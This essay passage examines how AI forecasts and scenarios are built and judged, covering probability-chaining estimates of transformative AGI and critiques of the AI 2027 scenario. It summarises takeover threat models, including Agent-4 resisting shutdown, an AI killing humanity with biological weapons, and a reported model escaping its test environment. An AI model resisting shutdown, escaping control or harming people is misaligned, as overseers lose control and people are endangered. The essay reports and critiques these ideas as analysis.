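Whether people who multiply stages do worse in practice is an open question, and the evidence on both sides here is anecdotal. Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, of the chance that doctors will one day revive a frozen body. Kaufman had multiplied the chances of avoiding about thirty things that could prevent it. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he replied that he wanted to see more examples before deciding that the method tends to give bad estimates. His own estimate can't be checked yet, which left Silver's as the only clear miss. Someone who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament,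 recalled that its top forecasters broke questions down like this all the time.

### The 0.4 percent estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made the most detailed use of the method on AI in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they put at $25 an hour. They listed ten events and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones.

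| Event, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier events | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns tasks faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry makes cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
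| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Sanders and Allyn-Feuer seem unlikely to have wanted to dismiss AI. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, which aims to build AGI, and Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK. They expected stunning advances within twenty years and said their 0.4 percent estimate was much lower than their intuition.

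They also anticipated the objection and conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They replied that they had kept the steps general enough to cover many routes, and that their probabilities really were conditional. Their 46 percent for chips and power, for instance, was far higher than the figure they would have given without assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. The same method gave them 41 percent for 2100, so it doesn't make every future look negligible.

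Readers could substitute their own numbers, but the authors predicted that these readers would struggle to get an overall probability above 10 percent. With ten steps, an average of 79 percent per step is enough for 10 percent overall. Reaching 50 percent takes an average of 93 percent, and many careful people would feel reckless giving estimates that high for all ten steps.

### What the critics said in 2023

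Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, objected that the list treated things that can compensate for one another as separate requirements. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and a more capable AI can make do with clumsier robots. He compared the method to adding up five random quantities, each as likely to be above its average as below. The total will be above average about half the time, but requiring all five to be above average gives a chance of one in 32.

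Christiano then partly withdrew the objection as it applied to running costs, after noticing that the paper did allow there for AI far more efficient than the brain. He remained puzzled about what the earlier percentages stood for. He also thought the third event by itself nearly implied the conclusion, because an AI that does a human's work for under $25 an hour already comes close to meeting the definition.

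Another critic noticed that the list includes five events that could derail AI progress but none that could speed it up. An international race, a surge of investment, or an expensive early AI that turned out to be good at science could all do so. If each had a 5 percent chance of bringing transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss that date, the estimate would rise from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent. With a 1 percent chance each, it would rise to about 3 percent. Sanders agreed that the list left out such events and that including them would give much higher numbers.

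This correction needs as much caution as the original estimate, though. An optimist who wants a higher estimate could list ten accelerating events, and at 5 percent each they would raise it to about 40 percent.

The dispute over Taiwan shows how hard conditioning is even for people who set out to do it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave war a 30 percent chance of derailing progress, mostly because Taiwan makes so many of the world's advanced chips. But the war step comes after a step in which chip production has grown massively, and by then much of it might be outside Taiwan. Sanders called this a great criticism and said they had perhaps anchored too much on where chips were made in 2023.

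Sanders and Christiano agreed that they differed mainly over how much AI would speed up its own development. If the speedup is large, success at one step makes nearly all the others more likely, and the combined probability moves towards the 44 percent of the opening example.

### The steps in late 2026

The estimate covers another seventeen years, but the software steps already look easier than they did in 2023, when Sanders thought the algorithms and data for AGI clearly did not exist yet. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. These are largely software tasks, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a debate between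 AGI optimists and sceptics that the year's evidence has not settled. Still, the 60 percent chance the estimate gave to finding the algorithms now looks low.

The step on running costs affects the result most, because it had the lowest probability, 16 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it would need at least a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold fall takes about four and a half years. The step still isn't certain, because a fixed test score is a much easier target than a working day in any occupation, but 16 percent is now hard to defend.

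The second step, fast learning, is more doubtful. Sanders based it on tasks where practice is slow and mistakes are expensive. His example was self-driving cars, which in 2023 were learning more slowly than teenagers. Christiano, who had already lost a bet by expecting driverless taxis too soon, put the chance of human-level self-driving within ten years at perhaps 80 percent. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week, though California has barred them from freeways. The evidence partly supports both men, since the cars did learn to drive, but only after years of collecting data on real roads.

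Better software is weak evidence about the robots step. Sanders noted that plenty of people would control robots remotely for $1 an hour, yet almost nobody hires them, which suggests that the obstacle is the robots' hardware.

Suppose a reader raises the probability for algorithms to 90 percent and for running costs to 50 percent, and leaves the other eight numbers alone. The product grows nearly fivefold, to 1.9 percent, which someone could still call negligible. To get a very different answer, the reader would have to change how the steps depend on one another or which steps are on the list.

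### Why the description changes the judgment

People who never multiply anything are also open to the effect. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that we attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has a degree of *support*, roughly how strong the evidence for it feels. The judged probability of a hypothesis A against its alternative B is A's share of the total:

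P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A. Listing the particular cases inside a hypothesis, which they called unpacking, tends to increase its support, because the list reminds people of cases they had overlooked and makes the others more prominent. Their experiments confirmed that people judge a hypothesis more probable when it is unpacked and less probable when its alternative is unpacked.

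With invented numbers for the question of whether humans will lose control of AI, the theory works like this:

| How the question is put | Support for "lose control" | Support for "keep control" | Judged chance of losing control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side unpacked | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Ways of losing control listed | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| Ways of keeping control listed | 1 | 8 | 11% |

When an author lists what a future requires, each requirement is also a way for that future to fail. Someone who reads that AGI needs new algorithms, cheap computing, good robots and peace over Taiwan has read four reasons why it might not arrive. A list of possible causes has the opposite effect. If an author writes that AGI could come from larger language models, a new learning method or a government crash programme, the reader gets three reasons to expect AGI and none to doubt it.

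This applies the theory slightly beyond what Tversky and Koehler tested, since they did not study long lists of steps whose probabilities a reader multiplies. The theory's formula implies that the judged probabilities of a hypothesis and its alternative add up to 100 percent, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Their finding counts against the formula more than against the effect of unpacking.

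The choice of breakdown can therefore reflect an author's preference even if the author estimates every probability honestly. An author who wants readers to worry about a catastrophe can list the routes to it, and one who wants to reassure them can list the conditions it requires. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how listing routes can overstate the risk. Ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 10 percent chance, give a 65 percent chance that at least one happens. If the right figure for each is 3 percent, that chance falls to 26 percent. Few readers could judge whether 3 or 10 percent is the better estimate for an event without precedent.

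### Checking a breakdown

A reader can check whether a late step's probability is conditional by imagining a world where all the earlier steps have happened. If the author's number would be the same in today's world, it probably isn't conditional. By this test, the probability for the chip step in the Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate appears to be conditional, but the one for the war step doesn't.

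For each step, it also helps to ask whether the future could happen without it. If so, the step should either get a higher probability or be combined with its alternatives into a single step. The estimate should also account for events that would speed things up, which are easy to leave out of a list of obstacles.

The most revealing check is to break down the opposite future in the same way. For transformative AGI *not* to arrive by 2043, every leading laboratory has to fall short, costs have to stop falling soon enough, no government can mount a successful crash programme, and so on. Ten such conditions at 80 percent each, multiplied as if independent, give 11 percent. Ten requirements for its arrival at 70 percent each gave 2.8 percent. Since AGI will either arrive by 2043 or not, the two figures should add up to 100 percent, but they add up to less than 14. If an author publishes only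 one of the calculations, readers can't see this inconsistency.

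## What storytelling adds to AI scenarios and leaves out

Even when authors get every probability in a scenario right, their choice of which futures to write about can skew readers' sense of the future. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suspected that people overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, which he called good-story bias. He argued that much of what people hear about the future comes from films, television and novels, so dramatic futures feel familiar and therefore realistic. His example of a neglected future was humanity going extinct without warning and with no successor. That may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch", so few people tell that story.

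Bostrom offered this as a supposition, and he called the research on how people misjudge risk ambiguous. Suppose dramatic futures have a combined probability of 20 percent and dull ones 80 percent, and writers are five times as likely to write about a dramatic future as a dull one. Dramatic futures will then fill 56 percent of published scenarios, even if every author describes the chosen future accurately. A reader who treats those scenarios as a fair sample will think a dramatic future is almost three times as likely as it is.

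It is less clear which AI futures the bias favours. The robot uprising is a stock film plot, which might make an AI takeover seem too likely. But humans in films usually put up a fight, and a takeover that kills most people within hours is closer to the kind of extinction that Bostrom said films don't show. He thought that correcting for the bias would shift probability towards catastrophes that make poor stories, and might raise the estimate of total risk. Someone who expects AI to disappoint could use the same correction to argue for a decade of modest office software, which would also make a poor film. Knowing about the bias doesn't settle that dispute, but it is a reason to check particular scenarios for events that serve the plot and lack evidence.

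### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped it and started again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies and decide what each would do next. Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the result in "an engaging style", and the team joked that the fun parts are his and the boring parts theirs. The team wrote the slowdown ending after finishing the race ending, starting from roughly the same premises.

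The AI 2027 team responds to the suspicion of bias by saying, "We weren't trying to reach any particular ending". Their method gives this some support, because an author who works forwards, one period at a time, has less opportunity to arrange early events to suit a conclusion than one who starts with the conclusion. The reviewer in Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* also expects rapid AI progress, but thinks the scenario reads like a "backwards rationalisation" for how a runaway advance in AI could happen.

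The rewrite weakens the team's defence a little, since by the second attempt they knew where their assumptions led. They had also set the pace early, when Kokotajlo put the arrival of artificial general intelligence in 2027 because that was his median estimate at the time. When later modelling moved his median to 2028, the team considered shifting the story by a year but decided it wasn't worth the work, because the implications would barely change.

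The denial covers only the race ending. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project explains that the slowdown ending was harder to write because "we were trying to get it to reach a good outcome" from a difficult starting point. Readers could easily take the two endings for forecasts of equal standing, although the authors steered only the slowdown ending towards a chosen outcome.

MIRI's reviewer doubted that Agent-4 would let the company shut it down in the slowdown ending. A commenter, Wei Dai, raised much the same objection to the scene in which the company locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate. In a reply that he and his colleagues published, Kokotajlo called the objection a good one and said he had thought of it earlier but decided not to change the story, because there were a few ways it could make sense. For instance, Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research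 but poor at corporate politics, or the committee might act out of its sight. He also suggested that Dai could treat the point as an objection to the slowdown ending's plausibility, since Agent-4 gets its way in the race ending.

That answer is candid, but "could make sense" is a standard for plots, and a best guess has to meet a higher one.

The tabletop exercises can reveal moves that a lone author would miss, but they can't show how likely the starting position is, because the organisers choose it. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, describes how outsiders lose sight of this. After Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI catastrophe, he argued that news media treat such a scenario as evidence of the threat, reasoning that serious people wouldn't rehearse for nothing.

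### One leader, one decision, two endings

*AI 2027* has a small cast. To avoid singling out real companies, Kokotajlo and colleagues invented OpenBrain, an American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and combined DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others into one Chinese rival, DeepCent.

A small cast is easier to follow, but it affects what can happen. A company with a nine-month lead can stop for six months to repair a dangerous model and still be in front, but with a one-month lead it would fall behind. Max Harms, whose review MIRI published, thought the team had been too quick to assume a single leader. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that AI would speed up its own development enough to turn even a short lead into a large gap in ability.

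The AI Futures Project later revised two of the features that had made the slowdown ending of its earlier scenario easier to tell. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. It also handles the shutdown of Agent-4 differently.

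The outcome of *AI 2027* depends on one decision. After a whistleblower tells the *New York Times* about a company's most advanced AI, an Oversight Committee of AI executives and political figures must weigh the danger of losing to China against the danger that the AI doesn't share human aims. If the committee presses on, the AI eventually kills everyone, and if it slows down and puts more resources into making the AI safe, humans survive. The scene gives readers a clear moment to care about, and perhaps something to campaign for, but it packs into one meeting what governments would normally spread over years of negotiation, legislation and half-measures.

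The race ending gives diplomacy even less space. In the passage the Inference reviewer quotes, the public mostly favours negotiating with China, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while winning, and he nods. The reviewer finds this extremely unrealistic. He argues that great powers fear anything that upsets the nuclear balance, so both sides would want ways to check on each other and nobody would be jubilant at pulling ahead. *AI 2027* may still be right that leaders would race, but the President's nod is characterisation and gives the reader no reason to believe they would.

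Superintelligence arrives in both endings. In the hopeful one, it advises the President, new medicines appear every week, most people live on a basic income, and power gathers around those who control the AI. The endings therefore differ in who controls superintelligence, and neither shows a future in which it takes another twenty years to arrive.

A story needs dates, and dates hide how unsure its author is about the timing. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, gave 80 percent ranges for the steps between strong test scores and a truly superhuman programmer. The range for one ability ran from two weeks to 18 months, and the range for making the AI cheap and fast enough ran from one month to four years. In the story, each step happens in a particular month, and the reviewer who drew attention to these ranges points out that a concrete scenario can't convey them.

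### Crashes, bottlenecks and politics

In fiction, an event unconnected to the plot looks like a mistake, but real stock markets crash for many reasons unrelated to AI, and a crash could slow AI down. In "An Optimistic 2027 Timeline", Yitzi's response to *AI 2027*, a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests together delay rapid AI progress into the next decade.

Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that this could happen. If a crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each had a 30 percent chance, they explained, none would make it into their story, although at least one would probably happen. If the three are independent, the chances work out like this:

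| Number of shocks | Chance | Story that shows it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.3% | *AI 2027* |
| Exactly one | 44.1% | |
| Exactly two | 18.9% | |
| All three | 2.7% | "An Optimistic 2027 Timeline" |

The 30 percent figures are only an illustration, but they show how good storytelling favors extreme futures. One author wants a story where everything goes smoothly and another wants one where everything goes wrong at once, so neither writes about a middling future with a single recession.

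A messy slowdown is even harder to dramatise than a crash. Anton Leicht, another critic the team replied to, argued that progress will slow as AI becomes important, because nimble start-ups turn into corporate service providers, serving customers uses computing power that would otherwise go into research, and society pushes back. The team accepted that these effects are real. But they answered that most of the development in their story happens behind closed doors within about a year, before AI has spread widely enough for the effects to matter much, and that private demonstrations would keep investors paying in the meantime.

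Steve Newman's objection concerns bottlenecks. The team estimated that reaching full superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help and about one year with it, and that AI would at one stage speed up research 250-fold. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits such gains. If a share *f* of the work can't go any faster, then however fast the rest becomes, the whole can speed up at most 1/*f* times:

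maximum speed-up = 1 / *f*

If a tenth of the work still went at the old pace, the overall speedup would be at most tenfold. For a 250-fold speedup, that share would have to be below 0.4 percent.

The team endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AI does everything better than the best human researchers, human slowness no longer limits research. He added that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be very important, unless cleverer AI gets far more out of each experiment. The Inference reviewer thinks this shortage already limits research, and expects superhuman programmers to speed it up by somewhere between 20 percent and threefold, compared with fivefold in the scenario. Neither side has shown that the other is wrong. Waiting for experiments to finish is hard to make into a good scene, so a reader of the story alone wouldn't know that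 its pace depends on how much the shortage slows research.

*AI 2027* includes domestic politics, though critics thought its version too orderly. Harms said it was a mistake to expect basically sane, predictable AI policy from the Trump administration. The team conceded that the quality of policy varied wildly, but cited a recent move to stop China getting Nvidia's H20 chips as a sign that the administration could take good advice. They were more exact about public opinion, forecasting that only 4 percent of people would name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027. When a critic called this too low, they replied that AI's most frightening abilities would stay secret and that climate change had just scored 1 percent. The forecast is part of a story, but events can prove it wrong, which isn't true of a detail like the President's nod.

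### Sixty words on the end of the world

How a story distributes detail may also show what its authors would rather not examine. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, complains that extinction scenarios tend to devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science and then "wrap up the omnicide part in two or three vague paragraphs".

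*AI 2027* describes an AI's mass killing of people in a passage of about sixty words, which Wennerberg (2026) quotes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* The AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until almost everyone carries them, and sets them off with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. The passage doesn't explain how the AI tests such weapons or hides the preparations from every government and laboratory in the world.

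Kaveh had always assumed that machines better than the best humans were possible, so he wants to know how and why they would kill nearly everyone. He thinks these are the hard parts. He argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that a coordinated worldwide attack is very hard to prepare in secret.

*On thinking about AI risks concretely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes but does not accept a standard reply from people who worry about extinction. They argue that you can be sure Magnus Carlsen will beat you at chess without knowing how, so the method doesn't matter. Kaveh answers that chess has no friction, such as having to wait for materials to arrive.

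The chess argument works only if the AI is already in a winning position, and people seem to disagree mainly about whether it would be. By the time of the killing in *AI 2027*, the AI directs a vast economy of robots and factories, so it probably wouldn't need a subtle plan. Whether robots could build such an economy by 2030 depends on mines, ports and machine tools. More detail about the nerve agent or the drones would make the ending more gruesome but wouldn't help answer that question.

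Uneven detail is weak evidence of bias by itself. The authors include a former OpenAI researcher and people who have worked on AI safety, so they naturally write most about what they know. A better test is whether the detail falls where informed readers have doubts, but critics disagree about which parts are doubtful. Kaveh accepts the claims about computing but doubts that the killing would happen. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for AI, thinks the argument fails on computing.

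### Marcus and the numbered agents

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus argues that the scenario relies on narrative technique, "not forecasting". He admires the craft and shares the aim of making people take AI's risks seriously. His main example is the series of five models, each more impressive than the last, which he says the scenario introduces without any real account of how anyone builds them.

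| Model | What it is like | What the story offers by way of explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-1 | Great at helping with AI research | It extends the agents that companies were demonstrating in 2025 |
| Agent-2 | Never really finishes training | Its copies produce synthetic training data day and night |
| Agent-3 | Thinks in a richer medium than text | "Neuralese recurrence and memory" |
| Agent-4 | Better at AI research than any human, with 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed | Unspecified algorithmic advances |
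| Agent-5 | Far beyond human geniuses in every field | None, according to Marcus |

Because the systems are numbered, a reader who has read about Agent-3 expects Agent-4, and its arrival feels like the normal course of events. Marcus objects in particular to the claim about synthetic data. He says companies can generate endless mathematics problems because they can check the answers, but nobody can check made-up data about what a 30 percent tariff would do to the world economy.

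Marcus also noticed that the story moves to the White House at the stage where a sceptic would ask how Agent-3 works. There, the President and his advisers have seen an early version and agree that AGI is probably imminent. This may be his best observation, because the invented President's agreement reads like testimony even though it isn't evidence. Marcus adds that the language is neutral in the early chapters and later becomes emotional, with more human terms for the AIs.

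Some of this criticism goes too far. *AI 2027* does sketch what the strange phrase in the table means: the model reasons through a channel with more capacity than written words. It is also unfair to ask for full instructions, since anyone who had them could build what the scenario describes. Marcus then estimates the probability of the whole story by giving eight conditions a 5 percent chance each and multiplying them, which yields about 4 in 100 billion. He assumes "for simplicity" that the conditions are independent, which is the mistake Yudkowsky warned about. If the first condition had a 5 percent chance and each of the others had a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the probability would be about 0.04 percent, ten million times higher.

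Marcus found one part of the project persuasive, an appendix on programming. He called it a decent argument that superhuman coding could come by 2027, but pointed out that only one of its three forecasts gave that at least a 50 percent chance. He thought the thriller around it hid this uncertainty.

Someone who had worked on *AI 2027* defended its presentation in the comments on the LessWrong post *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. The commenter, who admitted to being biased, thought the project was unusually good at trying to be compelling only if its claims were true. That standard is useful, but the project meets it unevenly. Exact dates, public bets and prizes for rival scenarios penalize an author for being wrong, but suspense and a troubled President make a story equally compelling whether its forecast is true or false.

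### titotal and the timeline model

Nobody can describe Agent-4 in advance, so the story's dates need other support, and the team published a timeline model to provide it. A computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Titotal suspected that the project went viral because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous, but thought the research was "pretty bad".

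The model estimates when a "superhuman coder" will exist, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its two methods extends a trend that METR measured, the growth in the length of task that AI can complete. The method starts with tasks of 15 minutes, completed 80 percent of the time, and assumes that this length doubles in the first 4.5 months. About 40 percent of the weight goes to a curve on which every doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. So the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on, and even an endless series of them adds up to a finite time:

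4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The length of task that AI can manage becomes infinite after 45 months. AI's present ability doesn't affect that date, because the starting length isn't part of the sum used to calculate it.

The starting task length has little effect on this curve's forecast. Suppose a superhuman coder has to handle tasks that take a person ten years, or about 20,000 working hours. The curve gets there in about 37 months starting from 15 minutes, and in about 45 months starting from 15 nanoseconds, a length 60 billion times shorter. These figures leave out the speed-up that the model adds for AI's help with research. An author who uses this curve largely fixes the answer by choosing 4.5 months for the first doubling and 10 percent less time for each doubling after it, and the original model treated the 10 percent as certain.

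Titotal then drew six curves that could each be said to fit METR's data, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. The two thresholds are the ones that two of the model's forecasters used.

| Assumption about progress | AI handles tasks of 1.5 months | AI handles tasks of 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s curve, with one forecaster's settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
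| The fast growth of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run rate continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

Titotal endorsed none of these. In April 2025 the data weren't enough to decide between the rows, so the choice came from judgment. METR has since measured much longer tasks, which makes the bottom row harder to defend.

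Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted to a Reddit user who had made a similar point about the curve that they had implemented it in a quick and dirty way and ought to make its influence clearer. They still thought growth of this kind was a real possibility, and said their other method, which estimates the gaps between test scores and real work, had influenced them more. Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before publication and agreed to drop one argument. His revised model treated the 10 percent as uncertain, and in his preferred method the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2030. Titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

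In *The Doom Franchise*, Ben Recht (2026) places the model behind *AI 2027* in the tradition of *The Limits to Growth*, which he says added charts and a computer simulation in the 1970s to warnings Paul Ehrlich had already made about population. He calls the effect "illusory objectivity". The comparison fits *AI 2027* well in one respect, because Kokotajlo had chosen the year before the published model existed, and the model served largely as a check on a date he already found reasonable. Readers who think the story was built from the calculation will trust the date too much.

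Still, titotal could find these faults only because the team had published its code and assumptions. A critic can show that a curve goes to infinity in 45 months whatever the starting point, but no one can check a scene in the Oval Office in a comparable way. Numbers can give a story undeserved authority, but they also give critics something to check, so a scenario without any would be harder to correct.

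### Do stories change what people believe?

All of this matters less if readers discount what they read, and the evidence that storytelling persuades is weaker than its critics and practitioners tend to assume. In 1982, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed research on vivid information and found that its effects on judgment were weak and inconsistent. Later work that pooled many experiments didn't find a strong effect either.

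Absorption in a story seems to matter more for persuasion than colourful detail. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock reported in 2000 that people who were more absorbed in a story held beliefs closer to those it implied. Pooled results on persuasion by stories in general also show small positive effects.

Psychologists conventionally call an effect small when it shifts the average by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If readers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a small effect would shift the average by 5 points, say from 15 to 20 percent. That would be hard to notice in one reader, but it could matter politically across the millions who read *AI 2027* if it lasted.

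Research on AI stories is thin, and much of it comes from people who want to raise concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study that compared several narratives about harm from AI. People found an invented story about an identifiable future victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed more compelling than the others, which came from real news reports. But the invented story differed from the others in its victim, weapon and future setting, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fiction. People may also find a story compelling without thinking it likely.

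In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one narrative in favour of safety rules worked with all of them. The narrative begins with present troubles such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turns to future catastrophe. Moving from the familiar to the strange is sound storytelling, and it fits the idea that a detail persuades most when it makes an odd claim feel natural. Focus groups can show which story people like best, but not whether a story works better than a plain statement or whether anyone's estimate of the risk changed.

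In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked 89 people for estimates before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. The audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and the event mixed arguments, conversation and questions, so the survey can't show whether a story caused any change in the estimates.

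In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, a climate change study with a cleaner design, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual report, a letter from an unnamed person in the future, or a letter that seemed to come from their own future child. An equivalent study of AI stories would give some people *AI 2027*, others a bare list of its forecasts, and a third group an equally well-written story in which progress stalls, then ask all of them for probabilities that day and a month later. None of the AI studies described here did that, so how much AI stories distort readers' estimates, if at all, is still a guess.

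Storytelling could even make warnings about AI less convincing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built on extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't find themselves in the story. Their evidence concerns action more than belief, and people can believe a warning without acting on it. Wennerberg describes something closer to disbelief. When he asked at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why people who protest against data centres have so little to do with people who fear extinction, the audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline". For listeners like these, the danger is easier to dismiss because it resembles a film.

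Wennerberg's other examples suggest that dropping the story doesn't solve the problem. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, which Wennerberg thought read like a fun fact about the office. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave perhaps a 20 percent chance that within a year AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally, but Wennerberg thought the post's many dry qualifications obscured the threat. Both men stated the probability that a story leaves out, yet Wennerberg thought neither had got the message across.

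## Whether wanting an outcome makes people think it likely

Good storytelling skews AI scenarios whatever their authors want, but most authors also care a great deal how the future turns out. This can lead to desirability bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. A critic looking for this bias in a scenario has to know what the author wants, and authors usually want several things at once.

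### Three things an author may want

An author may hope for or dread the future in her story. She may want governments or companies to adopt a policy the story supports. She may also want people to believe her, or events to prove her right.

These wishes can pull the same estimate in different directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, first-named author of *AI 2027*, writes about AI killing everyone. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* about AI compressing 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. The table shows which way each wish would push the author's estimate if it had any effect.

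| Wish | Kokotajlo on extinction | Amodei on the defeat of disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About the outcome | He dreads it, so he might underrate its chances | He longs for it, so he might overrate its chances |
| About policy | He wants governments to slow AI down, so a high estimate helps him | He wants democracies to keep a lead in AI, so it helps him if powerful AI looks close |
| About being believed | Wild claims lose readers, so a moderate estimate is safer | Wild claims lose readers, so a moderate estimate is safer |

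A hopeful author may hold back in order to be believed. Amodei explains in his essay that he had mostly avoided talking about AI's benefits, partly because the head of an AI company who does so can sound like a propagandist. If governments believe Kokotajlo's warning and act in time to avoid the catastrophe, his prediction will look wrong.

### Cards, football and wheat

People usually expect the side they support to win. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93 percent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73 percent of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted a win for Hoover, who lost badly. But *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) points out that such figures don't show that wishes cause expectations. What voters know about a candidate can shape both how much they like him and whether they expect him to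 win, and some voters may come to support whoever they expect to win.

They therefore reviewed only experiments in which the researchers decided which outcome people would want, and in which people had no control over the result. Most used cards. In the original version, from 1951, children drew from packs with a known share of picture cards, which won them a point in some packs and lost them a point in others. When only a tenth of the cards were pictures, almost half of the children expected to draw a picture if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose a point.

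Adults show a smaller effect. Across 12 groups totaling 841 people, the odds of predicting a card were 2.26 times as high when the card brought a gain. Someone who would otherwise predict it half the time would predict it 69 percent of the time.

The effect vanished when people had to say how probable the card was, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations across nine groups. *The Desirability Bias In Predictions* attributes this to "biased guessing", meaning that people often judge the odds realistically but pick the outcome they want when they have to make an arbitrary guess.

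This matters for scenarios because a scenario writer has to choose what happens, while a forecaster can answer "50 percent". Suppose a story has ten points where two outcomes are equally likely, and its author leans towards the outcome he prefers as strongly as the card players did. On average, about seven of the ten will go his way, compared with five for an unbiased author. If asked for probabilities, he might still sincerely say 50 percent for each. The comparison is loose, since a writer deciding whether China steals an AI model has reasons to weigh and the card players had none. But it gives readers a reason to trust an author's stated probabilities more than the events in the story.

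Krizan and Windschitl found only seven experiments on events less artificial than card draws, and the evidence was mixed. The average effect in the five where they could calculate one was small, at 0.20 of a standard deviation. In two experiments, researchers split people into arbitrary teams for a darts contest, and people rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In another, some people would receive a lottery ticket if the stock market moved by a certain amount and others would receive one if it didn't, but the first group thought the move no likelier than the second did.

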